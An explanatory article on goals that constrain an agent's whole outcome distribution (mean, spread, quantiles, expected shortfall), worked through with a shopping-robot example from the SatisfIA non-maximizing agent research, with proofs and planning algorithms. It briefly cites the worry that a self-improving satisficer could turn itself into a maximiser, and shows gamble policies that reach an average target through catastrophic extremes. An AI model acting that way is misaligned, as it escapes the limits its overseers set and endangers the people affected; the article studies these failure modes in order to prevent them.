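# Goals that set limits on the whole distribution of outcomes: mean, spread and quantiles

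## What a goal about a distribution of outcomes is

A distributional goal divides the probability distributions of final outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An agent meets the goal if the way it acts leads to an acceptable distribution. Most theories of agents use a simpler kind of goal, in which the agent should maximize a single number or bring it to a stated level. Distributional goals appear in finance, control engineering and research on artificial agents.

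A domestic example contains most of the ingredients. Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a sequence of web posts, describes with his co-authors Simon Dima and Simon Fischer a household robot that goes out to buy apples. Four clauses state how things should stand at the end of the trip:

- the mean number of apples in stock is 26;
- the standard deviation of that number is at most 3;
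- its 5 per cent quantile is at least 10;
- the number of humans still alive has a 5 per cent quantile of 8 billion or more.

The figure of 26 comes from a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve. The last clause limits how much the shopping may burden other people. The posts document SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise an objective. Its members call this kind of goal an "aspiration", meaning that it consists of constraints and has no function to maximise.

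### From a policy to a distribution

The robot can choose its policy, the rule it uses to select an action in each situation, possibly at random. It can't guarantee a final number of apples, because shops sell out and deliveries fail. But anyone who knows the policy and the probabilities of events in the robot's environment can calculate the probability of every possible final stock. Together, these probabilities are the outcome distribution.

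Suppose a fruit van comes down the street on 96 days out of 100, and the robot's policy is to wait for it. When the van comes, the robot rolls a twelve-sided die and takes 28 apples if it rolls a one and 27 otherwise. The robot therefore ends up with no apples with probability 0.04, 27 apples with probability 0.96 × 11/12 = 0.88, and 28 apples with probability 0.96 × 1/12 = 0.08. The outcome distribution combines the randomness of the van and the die without distinguishing between them.

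The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Textbook versions add a reward for each step, and the agent's task is to maximise the sum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the reward. Its model has a start state, a set of terminal states at which an episode ends, and an evaluation function that records how much some quantity, such as apples in the bag or euros in the purse, changes at each step. The model does not treat more of that quantity as better. The running total is the amount accumulated so far, and the outcome is its value at the end of the episode.

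They also assume that the world never returns to a state it has left, so every episode ends and a planner can compute averages by working backwards from the last step. To get the outcome distribution, one multiplies the probabilities along each path from start to finish, then adds the products for paths that end on the same running total. A distribution is feasible if at least one policy in the model produces it.

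### Mean, spread and tails

Write X for the final number of apples. The mean is each possible number times its probability, summed over all possible numbers:

E[X] = Σ x · P(X = x)

The mean is the first of the moments, which are the means of the powers of X. The second moment is E[X²]. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, and the first two moments suffice to compute it:

Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²] = E[X²] − (E[X])²

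The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, which brings the measure back from squared apples to apples.

A quantile marks a point in the distribution. The 5 per cent quantile is the smallest value x for which the chance of ending at or below x is at least 5 per cent. For any level α:

q(α) = min{x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α}

For a robot that buys whole apples, requiring the 5 per cent quantile to be at least 10 means that the chance of getting 9 apples or fewer must stay below 5 per cent. Defining a quantile as the smallest qualifying value matters when outcomes can take only separate values. If a fair coin decides between 0 and 52 apples, every value from 0 up to 52 could serve as the 50 per cent quantile, so the quantile is defined as the smallest of these, 0.

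Expected shortfall is the average outcome within the worst given share of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain it with a sample: sort the results from worst to best, take the lowest 5 per cent and average them. With 1,000 shopping trips on record, that means the 50 worst. The same two mathematicians supplied an exact formula that also works for lumpy outcomes. In the notation used here, where 1{X ≤ q(α)} equals 1 if X is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise, it reads:

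ES(α) = (1/α) · ( E[X · 1{X ≤ q(α)}] + q(α) · (α − P(X ≤ q(α))) )

The first term adds up everything at or below the quantile. If many cases fall exactly on the quantile, this sum includes more than the worst 5 per cent, and the second term subtracts the excess. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, call this quantity the tail mean and call its negative the expected shortfall, since they write about losses. For apples it is more natural to leave the sign unchanged, so that a higher expected shortfall is better.

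Five policies show how the measures come apart. The grocer in the table never runs out.

| Policy | Final apples | Mean | SD | 5% quantile | Expected shortfall (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 26 from the grocer | 26 for certain | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Toss a coin, buy 23 or 29 | 23 (50%), 29 (50%) | 26 | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| Toss a coin, buy 0 or 52 | 0 (50%), 52 (50%) | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the van | 0 (4%), 27 (88%), 28 (8%) | 26 | 5.3 | 27 | 5.4 |
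| Buy 40 from the grocer | 40 for certain | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The van row has a higher 5 per cent quantile than buying 26 apples for certain, although the robot comes home empty-handed on 4 days in 100. On the worst five days in a hundred, it brings home nothing four times and 27 apples once, an average of 5.4. In their 2001 paper, Acerbi and Tasche attribute this problem to what the quantile measures. It gives the smallest loss among the worst cases, so it stays the same however bad the rest of those cases become.

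### The ladder of goals

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer mention four ways to state a goal about how an episode ends. In order of generality, with an apple version of each:

1. One desired state: exactly 26 apples.
2. A set of acceptable states: anything from 20 to 32 apples.
3. One desired distribution: 25, 26 or 27 apples, with a probability of one third each.
4. A set of acceptable distributions: every distribution with mean 26, SD at most 3 and so on.

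The last form includes all the others as special cases. A desired state is equivalent to a distribution with all its probability on that state, and a single desired distribution is an acceptable set with one member. Goals about states also tend to become goals about distributions when outcomes depend on chance. If the van is the only source of apples, no policy guarantees between 20 and 32 of them, so the goal as stated is infeasible. The household can instead ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of 20 to 32 apples, which is a condition on the outcome distribution.

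A goal that asks for one particular distribution is strangely strict. A robot that reliably brings 26 apples fails the version in the list because its results vary too little. Dima and colleagues cite an example of such goals from the literature, active inference, a theory in which an agent aims to produce a particular probability distribution of observations. They consider the space of all distributions too wide for the formal study of many questions about such agents, and goals about a single number too narrow for many applications. They propose an intermediate kind of goal, in which the agent tracks several quantities and the vector of their means has to fall into a given convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. One of their examples is an order for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any proportion, at no more than 1 euro apiece. The order constrains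 the means of several quantities but not their spread.

Single-number targets are separate from the ladder. For the apples, the obvious ones are to make the mean as large as possible, at least 26, or equal to 26. The last two are also acceptable sets, but very coarse ones, because each includes every distribution whose mean meets the target. "At least 26" therefore includes the distribution produced by a robot that buys up the whole market.

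Which distributions satisfy an instruction to maximise depends on what is feasible, so nobody can write them down in advance. If the household gives its maximising robot a lorry and a credit card, the purchase that satisfied the instruction yesterday no longer does, because a better one is now possible. An acceptable set stays the same when the agent becomes more capable, though the agent may be able to achieve more of the distributions in it. This is much of the reason people who worry about capable machines are interested in goals defined by an acceptable set. Dima and colleagues point out that a maximiser with a slightly wrong objective often takes extreme or nonsensical actions. They propose a different approach, in which the agent usually has many policies that satisfy the goal and can use that freedom to favour cautious ones.

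### What each apple clause excludes

The mean clause rules out averages that are too high as well as too low, so it excludes getting exactly 40 apples every time and getting exactly 20 every time. On its own it rules out little else. It allows the coin toss between 0 and 52, which leaves the household with no apples half the time and twice as many as it wants the other half. It also allows a policy that brings no apples 99 times in 100 and 2,600 the remaining time.

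The SD clause rules out these gambles. The coin toss has an SD of 26, since every outcome is 26 away from the mean, and the van policy fails with an SD of 5.3. A coin toss between 23 and 29 has an SD of 3, exactly the limit, so it passes. Without the mean clause, though, a robot that always stays at home would satisfy the SD limit, because its result never varies. The SD also treats 10 apples too many the same as 10 too few.

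On its own, the quantile clause rules out the coin toss between 0 and 52 but allows the van and the 40 apples. It is the only apple clause that specifically limits shortage.

A robot may also choose at random between two whole policies at the start of the day, which produces a mixture of their outcome distributions. If both policies satisfy the three apple clauses, the mixture does too. Its mean is still 26, the average squared distance from 26 is still at most 9, and the chance of 9 apples or fewer is still below 5 per cent. The limit on spread might not hold if the policies had different means. Buying 20 apples for certain and buying 32 for certain both have an SD of 0, but a coin toss between them has an SD of 6.

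### Why the apple quantile clause is redundant

Given the other two apple clauses, a floor under the quantile excludes nothing more. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance that a quantity falls v or more SDs below its mean, whatever the shape of its distribution. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, credit the inequality to a 1928 paper by Cantelli. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes that it apparently goes back to Chebyshev's work of 1874.

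The proof takes a few lines. Let the SD be 3, and let Z = (26 − X)/3 be the shortfall in apples, counted in SDs. Z has mean 0 and variance 1. Choose any positive v and look at the square of (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²). This square is never negative, and whenever Z is at least v it is at least 1. Its mean therefore cannot be smaller than the chance that Z is at least v. The mean of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + 2v·E[Z] + v²·E[Z²], which equals 1 + v², and so:

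P(Z ≥ v) ≤ (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²)

Ten apples are 16 fewer than 26, which makes v = 16/3. Putting this in gives:

P(X ≤ 10) ≤ 1/(1 + 256/9) = 9/265 ≈ 0.034

Any policy with a mean of 26 apples and an SD of 3 has less than a 3.4 per cent chance of yielding 10 or fewer, which is a stricter limit than the quantile clause sets. A smaller SD lowers this bound further.

Even 3.4 per cent is pessimistic. Ion and colleagues show that only one distribution reaches the bound, and it puts all its probability on two values. For the apples these are 10, with probability 9/265, and 26 9/16, with probability 256/265. If the distribution has a single peak, their results lower the bound to four ninths of that, about 1.5 per cent. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve, the chance would be roughly one in twenty million.

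The inequality also shows how far the permitted SD would have to rise before the quantile clause mattered. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) uses it to show that the α quantile lies at most √((1 − α)/α) SDs below the mean. For the 5 per cent quantile, that factor is √19, or about 4.36. With a mean of 26 and an SD of 3, the quantile is therefore at least 26 − 3√19, or about 12.9 apples. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the distribution that reaches this bound, which here is 12.9 apples with probability 5 per cent and 26.7 otherwise.

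If s is the permitted SD, the lowest possible quantile is 26 − s√19. This falls below 10 when s exceeds 16/√19, about 3.67, and only then does the quantile clause exclude anything. This assumes the robot can buy fractions of an apple. If it can buy only whole apples, the threshold rises to about 3.91, and the first policy excluded is one that brings 9 apples with probability 5 per cent, 26 with probability 10 per cent and 27 with probability 85 per cent. A household that allowed an SD of 4 would need the quantile clause to reject this policy.

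A floor of 10 under the expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5 per cent of trips, would also be redundant until the permitted SD passed 3.67. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions or Quantiles?*, study sets of distributions with a given mean, a cap on the variance and limits on the average of the tail. In finance, such a set describes what an analyst does not know about a loss, but the same mathematics applies when it describes what the household will accept from the robot. Applied to apples, their bound puts the expected shortfall at no less than 26 − 3√19, or 12.9, the same as for the quantile.

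For the number of people alive at the end, the goal sets a quantile but no mean or SD, so it places no limit on how bad the cases below the 5 per cent mark may be.

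## The apple shopper that aims only at an average

Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the SatisfIA project, which has about 15 part-time volunteers, according to its website. Its partners include the AI Safety Camp, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Heitzig and an intern first built agents that learn by trial and error, but the difficulties they met had more to do with the learning than with the goals they wanted to study. He then switched to planning, in which the agent starts with a model of its environment and uses it to calculate what to do. The first post in the sequence, *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, tells this history and describes the work as exploratory, with no clear conclusions yet.

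The planner's first goal is for the mean of the running total at the end of the episode to equal a stated value, the aspiration. For the weekly apples, the household subtracts its current stock from 26 and gives the robot the difference as its target. If the robot brings too few apples this week, next week's target is higher, so the errors do not accumulate. A household that shops every week can therefore accept a robot that meets its target only on average. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer add that the total should not vary too much from trip to trip, but the first goal does not limit this variation.

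### How the robot gets from a target to a purchase

A smaller errand illustrates the algorithm. The robot can walk to a market, which always gets it there. It can take public transport, such as a bus, which reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot home with nothing. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The household wants 2.5 apples on average.

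Before acting, the robot works backwards from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest mean it could still achieve from each point. This range is the point's feasibility interval. At the market, the interval is 3 to 6. Walking has the same interval because it always leads to the market. Taking the bus gives two thirds of those values, 2 to 4, and staying at home gives 0. The interval from home is therefore 0 to 6.

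To write this down in general, let Vmin(s) and Vmax(s) be the ends of the interval for a state s, let Qmin(s,a) and Qmax(s,a) be the ends for taking action a in that state, and let δ be the change in the number of apples during the step. Then:

Qmin(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) · (δ + Vmin(s′))

Vmin(s) = the smallest Qmin(s,a) among the available actions

The upper ends use the same calculation, with the largest value in place of the smallest. In a terminal state both ends are 0, because the shopper can get no more apples.

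For each action, the robot then works out what mean it would aim for if it took that action. It does this by clipping 2.5 to the action's interval, which means picking the value in the interval closest to 2.5.

| Action at home | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Aspiration after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next it picks two candidates: an under-achieving action, with an aspiration of at most 2.5, and an over-achieving one, with an aspiration of at least 2.5. Within those limits the choice is free. Suppose it picks staying at home and walking. It has to walk with a probability p that brings the mixture to 2.5:

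p = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6

So the robot rolls a die, stays at home if it rolls a one and otherwise walks to the market. When it gets there, its aspiration is 3 and it buys one pack.

If it picks staying at home and the bus instead, p is 1, because the bus already has an aspiration of exactly 2.5. The robot takes the bus and then rescales its aspiration to fit the state it ends up in. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the interval for the bus, its new aspiration is the value a quarter of the way up the new state's interval. This is 3.75 at the market and 0 back at home. Rescaling preserves the mean, since 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. To average 3.75 at the market, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

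### Why the average comes out right

The theorem requires that the model predict the probabilities of the next states correctly and that the starting aspiration lie within the start state's feasibility interval. If both conditions hold, the expected total equals the aspiration, whichever candidates the robot picks.

The proof works backwards from the end. In a terminal state the aspiration is 0 and the robot gets nothing more, so the claim holds there. Now take an earlier state and suppose the claim already holds for every state that can follow. Write e(s) for the aspiration in state s and e(s,a) for the aspiration attached to action a. Rescaling finds the relative position λ of e(s,a) in the action's interval and carries it over to the next state:

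λ = (e(s,a) − Qmin(s,a)) / (Qmax(s,a) − Qmin(s,a))

e(s′) = (1 − λ) · Vmin(s′) + λ · Vmax(s′)

If an interval has no width, λ is set to 1/2 by convention. Averaging over the possible next states gives:

Σ P(s′ | s,a) · (δ + e(s′)) = (1 − λ) · Qmin(s,a) + λ · Qmax(s,a) = e(s,a)

The first equality holds because λ is the same for every next state and the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. So each action meets its own aspiration on average. The robot chose p to make the weighted sum of the two action aspirations equal e(s), so the state also meets its aspiration on average. The same argument applies to the state before it, and so on back to the start.

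The apples the robot has just received enter the rule for e(s′) only through the intervals, because the interval for an action includes δ and the interval for the next state does not.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the bus actually reaches the market only half the time, a robot that follows the bus policy brings home 3.75/2, or about 1.9 apples on average, while the mixture of walking and staying at home still gives 2.5. The problem is harder for learning agents, which must estimate the ends of the intervals from experience. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, an account of the internship that came before the planning work, compares this with ordinary Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each action and takes the best. An ordinary Q-learning agent only has to rank the best action first, but an agent that rescales must also get the sizes of the values right.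 In the internship's experiments, rescaling was less stable than a cruder rule.

### Other ways to carry the target forward

The cruder rule is to subtract what the agent has already received from its target, so an agent with a target of 10 that has just received 1 aims for 9 from then on. The internship account has an example in which this goes wrong. The first step brings either 15 or 1, with equal probability. After receiving 15, the agent would need −5, which it has no way to get, so it finishes at 15. After receiving 1, it collects another 9 and finishes at 10. The average is therefore 12.5, not 10. To average 10, the agent would have to finish at 5 after receiving 1, to offset a surplus that arises only when it receives 15.

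Rescaling raises the target on successful trips to make up for failed ones. If the household asks for 2.5 apples, a robot that reaches the market by bus aims for 3.75, because on some mornings the bus fails. The extra apples make sense over many trips, but they make little sense for a single trip on which the bus didn't fail.

A different variant keeps the mean right but adds needless randomness. In this variant, the robot also rescales instead of clipping at the earlier stage, when it works out an aspiration for each action. Suppose it can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and its target is one apple. On the first day, the feasible range for the total is 0 to 2, and the target lies halfway up. Buying nothing leaves a range of 0 to 1, so the aspiration becomes 0.5. Buying one apple leaves a range of 1 to 2, so the aspiration becomes 1.5. The robot tosses a coin to choose between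 these actions. Either way, it starts the second day with an aspiration of half an apple and tosses again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

With clipping, the robot gets exactly one apple. The target of 1 lies in both actions' intervals, so clipping leaves the aspiration at 1 for both. The robot's aspiration for the second day is then 0 if it bought an apple on the first day and 1 if it did not. This is why the algorithm clips when it evaluates actions and rescales only once the next state is known.

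### One mean, three spreads

Clipping does not determine how much the result varies, because the robot can still choose among different policies. At least three policies for the market errand have a mean of 2.5 apples, including the two already mentioned. In the third, the robot tosses a biased coin in the morning. With probability 5/12 it buys as many apples as it can, and with probability 7/12 it buys none.

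| Policy | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Take the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Maximise or minimise | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

For the bus, the second moment is 9 × 1/2 + 36 × 1/6 = 10.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 6.25, leaves 4.25. The other two rows follow in the same way. In fact, for any policy in this market with a mean of 2.5,

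Var(X) = 1.25 + 18 · P(X = 6)

so walking or staying at home has the smallest variance possible here, and the toss between extremes has the largest.

None of the three ever brings home exactly 2.5 apples. A reader of the internship account worried that a powerful agent with such a goal would go to unreasonable lengths to maximize the probability of getting the exact number. The reply, in the comments on *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, was that the algorithm doesn't use that probability, only the average over many trials. A further comment adds that an agent that often works this way can be expected to meet its goals on average if the chance events are sufficiently independent and the returns are bounded.

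Some goals allow only one trial. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer imagine an agent asked to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state, as measured by global mean temperature. The toss between maximising and minimising would meet this goal by causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with carefully chosen probabilities. They use the toss only to prove that every value in the feasibility interval is attainable, and they call it catastrophic for safety.

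The danger grows with what the agent can do. If each extreme policy always gives the same result, the variance of the toss is the target's distance from the upper end of the interval times its distance from the lower end, here 3.5 × 2.5 = 8.75. If the robot has enough money to buy 600 apples and the same target of 2.5, it brings home 600 apples one day in 240 and none on the others, and the variance rises to about 1,494.

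Tossing the coin again at each step does not help much. In the market, the robot would choose the upper extreme with probability 0.54 at each decision, and the variance would be about 6.5. The totals might be less extreme over a long episode, but every action would still be extreme.

### Choosing the two candidates

The algorithm avoids the toss by clipping, though not completely. If an action's interval does not contain the current aspiration, clipping moves the aspiration to one end of the interval, and a robot that takes this action behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. The robot that walks to the market for 2.5 apples has to buy the minimum there. This is harmless with apples, but moderate behaviour therefore depends largely on the choice of candidates.

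Dima and colleagues describe a quick way to keep the variance down, which is to prefer actions whose aspirations are close to the current one. In the market this rule picks the wrong policy. It favors the bus, whose aspiration of exactly 2.5 matches the current one, even though the bus has more than three times the variance of walking or staying at home. The rule includes the randomness the robot adds now by mixing actions, but not the randomness the bus and the later purchase will add. Dima and colleagues call the rule myopic and consider it more principled to forecast the variance of the whole total.

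Rules meant to prevent extreme actions can be just as short-sighted. In Heitzig's example, an agent has a week to come home with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If the rule favours actions that leave the aspiration near the middle of what is feasible, the agent harvests six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. If the rule favours small daily harvests, the agent does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth and has to pick six on each of the last two. Under either rule, the agent reaches 14 apples but takes the largest possible action twice.

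### Aspiration intervals

An exact mean is a demanding target in its own way. Suppose the robot walks with probability w, takes the bus with probability b, and buys two packs with probability q once it is at the market. The mean is 2.5 only if these three numbers satisfy

(w + 2b/3) · (3 + 3q) = 2.5

The infinitely many solutions form a surface inside the three-dimensional space of possible policies, and a small change in one probability usually makes a policy miss the target. Maximisation is stricter, because the only policy that maximises the mean is to walk and buy two packs every time. Heitzig therefore replaces the single value with an aspiration interval, such as 2 to 3 apples, and accepts any policy whose mean falls inside it. The acceptable policies then fill a layer with some thickness. One of them is to walk every time and buy one pack, which always yields exactly three apples.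 Most households would probably prefer this policy, but the exact target of 2.5 excluded it.

The algorithm needs few changes. For each action, the robot moves the aspiration interval as little as possible to fit it into the action's feasibility interval, and shortens it if it is too long. It then picks two candidates, one with its interval's midpoint at or below the current interval's midpoint and one with it at or above, and chooses p so that their midpoints average to the current one. When it sees the next state, it rescales both ends of the interval. The mixture of the two candidate intervals has the same midpoint as the current interval and is no longer than it, so it lies within the current interval. The mean therefore ends up within the episode's starting interval.

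This version makes little use of its extra freedom. A robot that always matches midpoints has a mean exactly at the midpoint of the starting interval, by the linearity argument of the earlier proof. For an interval of 2 to 3, that mean is 2.5. The later algorithm by Dima and colleagues is more flexible because the agent can start with any available action. The agent then gives that action the highest probability that keeps the mixture of aspirations inside the interval, and uses another action to balance it only as much as necessary. If the robot narrows its aspiration for walking to the single value 3, it can walk every time.

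### An exact mean and "at least"

If the upper end of the aspiration interval is the highest mean the agent can achieve, its goal becomes a mean of at least the lower end. Such an agent is a form of satisficer, a decision-maker that accepts any option above a threshold. Stuart Armstrong, quoted in the internship account, points out that a satisficer able to improve itself can easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximiser. In the market, it would then buy six apples every time.

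A robot whose mean must equal 2.5 can't buy six apples every time, but it can buy six apples on five trips in twelve and none on the others. An exact mean therefore still allows occasional maximisation, and the less often the robot maximises, the more extreme those purchases can be.

With the algorithm of Dima and colleagues, even an agent that starts as a satisficer may lose the option to maximise, because the algorithm can shorten the agent's aspiration interval as it moves to the next state but never lengthens it. For example, a robot that wants at least 2.5 apples on average starts with an interval from 2.5 to 6. If it chooses the bus, the interval has to shrink to 2 to 4 to fit the averages possible by bus, and some chance of walking instead makes up for the part below 2.5. If the bus gets through, the robot could achieve any mean from 3 to 6 at the market, but its interval is only two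 apples long and now runs from 3.5 to 5.5. Buying two packs for certain would give 6, which is above the interval, so the robot has to choose at random between one pack and two.

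## The apple shopper with limits on spread and bad tails

A robot that aims only for an average may gamble to reach it. The household's full goal rules out such gambles. A planner that works with averages can still handle all four clauses of the goal, because each clause limits the average of some quantity at the end of the trip.

| Clause | Quantity at the end of the trip | Condition on its mean |
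|---|---|---|
| Mean of 26 apples | X | equal to 26 |
| SD of at most 3 | X² | at most 685 |
| 5% quantile of at least 10 apples | 1 if X is 9 or less, otherwise 0 | below 0.05 |
| 5% quantile of at least 8 billion people | 1 if fewer than 8 billion are alive, otherwise 0 | below 0.05 |

The second row follows from the formula for the variance, E[X²] − (E[X])². With a mean of 26, an SD of at most 3 requires E[X²] to be at most 26² + 3² = 685. The last two rows work because a quantity that is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise has a mean equal to the probability of the event. Solvers for such problems usually need "at most" instead of "below". Changing "below 0.05" to "at most 0.05" adds only the cases in which the chance of a shortage is exactly 5 per cent.

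Dima and colleagues write goals about events in this way, with a lower limit on the probability of each desirable event and an upper limit on the probability of each undesirable one. They treat low variance as one of several criteria by which the agent may choose among actions, so the agent favours it but doesn't guarantee it. The row with X² uses an idea from *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011), which covers planning for a mean and a variance together but not for quantiles.

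### The running total as part of the state

If the robot has n apples and gets δ more, the square of its total rises by

(n + δ)² − n² = 2nδ + δ²

The increase depends on n, so the planner has to treat "at the market with 9 apples" and "at the market with 12 apples" as different states. It also needs this distinction to determine whether the trip will end with fewer than 10 apples. For the last clause, it only has to record whether the number of people has fallen below 8 billion.

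A robot that ignores its running total can miss opportunities. In an example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, an agent can stop with nothing or accept a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, it can take one more unit or decline it. If the total must not vary at all, an agent that knows its total accepts the gamble, takes the extra unit only if the gamble paid 0, and always finishes with 1. Without knowing its total, the agent has to refuse the gamble and finishes with 0.

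The same knowledge can produce odd behaviour. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that a decision-maker with unexpectedly large early gains may deliberately take losses later to keep the variance small. For example, a robot that received too many apples at the first stall might throw some away.

Once the state includes the running total, the planner can describe a whole policy by a list of probabilities. Let z(s,n,a) be the probability that the robot is at some point in state s with n apples and then takes action a. Whatever flows into a combination of state and total must flow out again:

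Σₐ z(s′,n′,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) · z(s,n,a)

The right-hand sum runs over every s, n and a for which the step to s′ brings the total to n′. At the start, the outgoing probabilities add up to 1. At the end, the probabilities that flow into the terminal states form the outcome distribution. The flow equations and every condition in the table are then linear in the unknowns z, so finding a policy becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem for which fast solvers exist. The planner recovers the policy by dividing z(s,n,a) by the sum of z(s,n,·) over all actions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that remembering the entire history doesn't let an agent achieve any combination of mean and variance that it couldn't achieve using only the time, the state, the running total and a random draw.

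### Why the mean has to be fixed

The second row of the table gives a convex set of acceptable distributions only because the first row fixes the mean. Without the first row, the household would accept buying 20 apples for certain and buying 32 for certain, but not a coin toss between the two.

A graph of E[X²] against E[X] shows why. Every certain outcome lies on the parabola E[X²] = (E[X])², and the SD limit allows points up to 9 above it. The two purchases lie at (20, 400) and (32, 1,024). Their mixture lies halfway between them, at (26, 712), which is above the limit of 685 for a mean of 26. The region under a parabola that curves upwards is not convex, but fixing the mean restricts it to a vertical slice, which is convex.

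Even a little freedom in the mean causes the problem. A distribution with mean 25 and SD 3 and another with mean 27 and SD 3 have a half-and-half mixture with mean 26 and an SD of about 3.16. A household that would accept any mean from 25 to 27 could instead limit the average squared distance from 26:

E[(X − 26)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − 26)² ≤ 9

This condition is linear whatever the mean is. It is somewhat stricter than the SD limit, because a policy with a mean of 25 or 27 must keep its SD below about 2.83.

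### A small case solved in full

The market errand, with its choice between walking, the bus and staying at home, is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the household wants a mean of 2.5 apples, an SD of at most 1.5 and a chance of at most 0.3 of getting none. Write p₀, p₃ and p₆ for the chances of ending with 0, 3 and 6 apples. The conditions are:

- p₀ + p₃ + p₆ = 1
- 3p₃ + 6p₆ = 2.5
- 9p₃ + 36p₆ ≤ 2.5² + 1.5² = 8.5
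- p₀ ≤ 0.3

The two equations leave one free number. Taking p₆ as that number gives p₀ = 1/6 + p₆ and p₃ = 5/6 − 2p₆. The mean square is then 7.5 + 18p₆, so the SD limit requires p₆ to be at most 1/18. The limit on coming home empty-handed requires only that p₆ be at most 2/15, so it excludes nothing more. The acceptable set is a line segment in the space of distributions:

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | SD |
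|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Other end | 2/9 | 13/18 | 1/18 | 1.5 |

The whole range is feasible. To reach the first end, the robot can walk with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, and otherwise stay at home. To reach the other end, it can walk with probability 7/9, buying two packs on one visit in 14 and one pack on the other visits.

Different policies can produce the same point on the segment. If w and b are the chances of walking and taking the bus, the flow equation for the market is p₃ + p₆ = w + 2b/3. A robot that tosses a coin each day to choose between walking and the bus, and always buys one pack, also ends up with nothing one time in six. This policy and the first one therefore rate the same under the household's goal. The robot can't always take the bus, because the household would then have no apples at least one time in three. It can take the bus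 with a probability of at most 2/3, walking on all other days.

The limit on the chance of coming home with nothing would begin to matter if the household lowered it below 2/9. Below 1/6, no policy would satisfy the goal.

### Steering several averages at once

A linear programme calculates the entire policy before the trip. Dima and colleagues instead have their agent carry its goal forward from step to step, as in the algorithm for a single mean, and keep some freedom in each decision. The feasible values from each state form an interval for one mean and a convex set in d dimensions for d means. This set has flat sides, and policies without randomness achieve the values at its corners.

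Such a set can have very many corners. Mannor and Tsitsiklis calculate these sets for the mean and the mean square by working backwards from the end, where the set for a robot with n apples is the single point (n, n²). They can then replace each set with a polygon that has few corners, which introduces a small error, but they note that this works less well in more than two dimensions.

Dima and colleagues keep only d + 1 corners, one for each of d + 1 reference policies they choose. For every state and action, they calculate the d means that each policy would produce. Each policy's means are the coordinates of one corner of a simplex, a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. The simplex lies inside the true feasibility set, so every point in it is attainable, but the agent ignores some attainable points outside it.

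The agent begins with an aspiration set, the part of the acceptable set of means that lies inside the start state's simplex. In each state it proceeds as follows:

1. It freely picks one candidate from all available actions. For each corner of the state's simplex, it also picks a candidate whose own simplex meets the line from the centre of the aspiration set to that corner.
2. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set towards the candidate's simplex and shrinks it just enough to fit inside.
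3. It looks for probabilities such that the mixture of the candidates' sets lies within the current aspiration set. Among these, it selects the ones that make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
4. It draws an action and carries it out. When it sees the next state, it shifts the action's set to the corresponding position in that state's simplex and shrinks it again if necessary.

The third step always has a solution because the corner candidates pull in all directions from the centre, so some mixture of them cancels the shifts. For the fourth step, the agent writes the centre of the action's set as a weighted average of the simplex's corners and uses the same weights in the next state. The average over all possible next states then equals the old centre, for the same reason that rescaling preserved a single mean.

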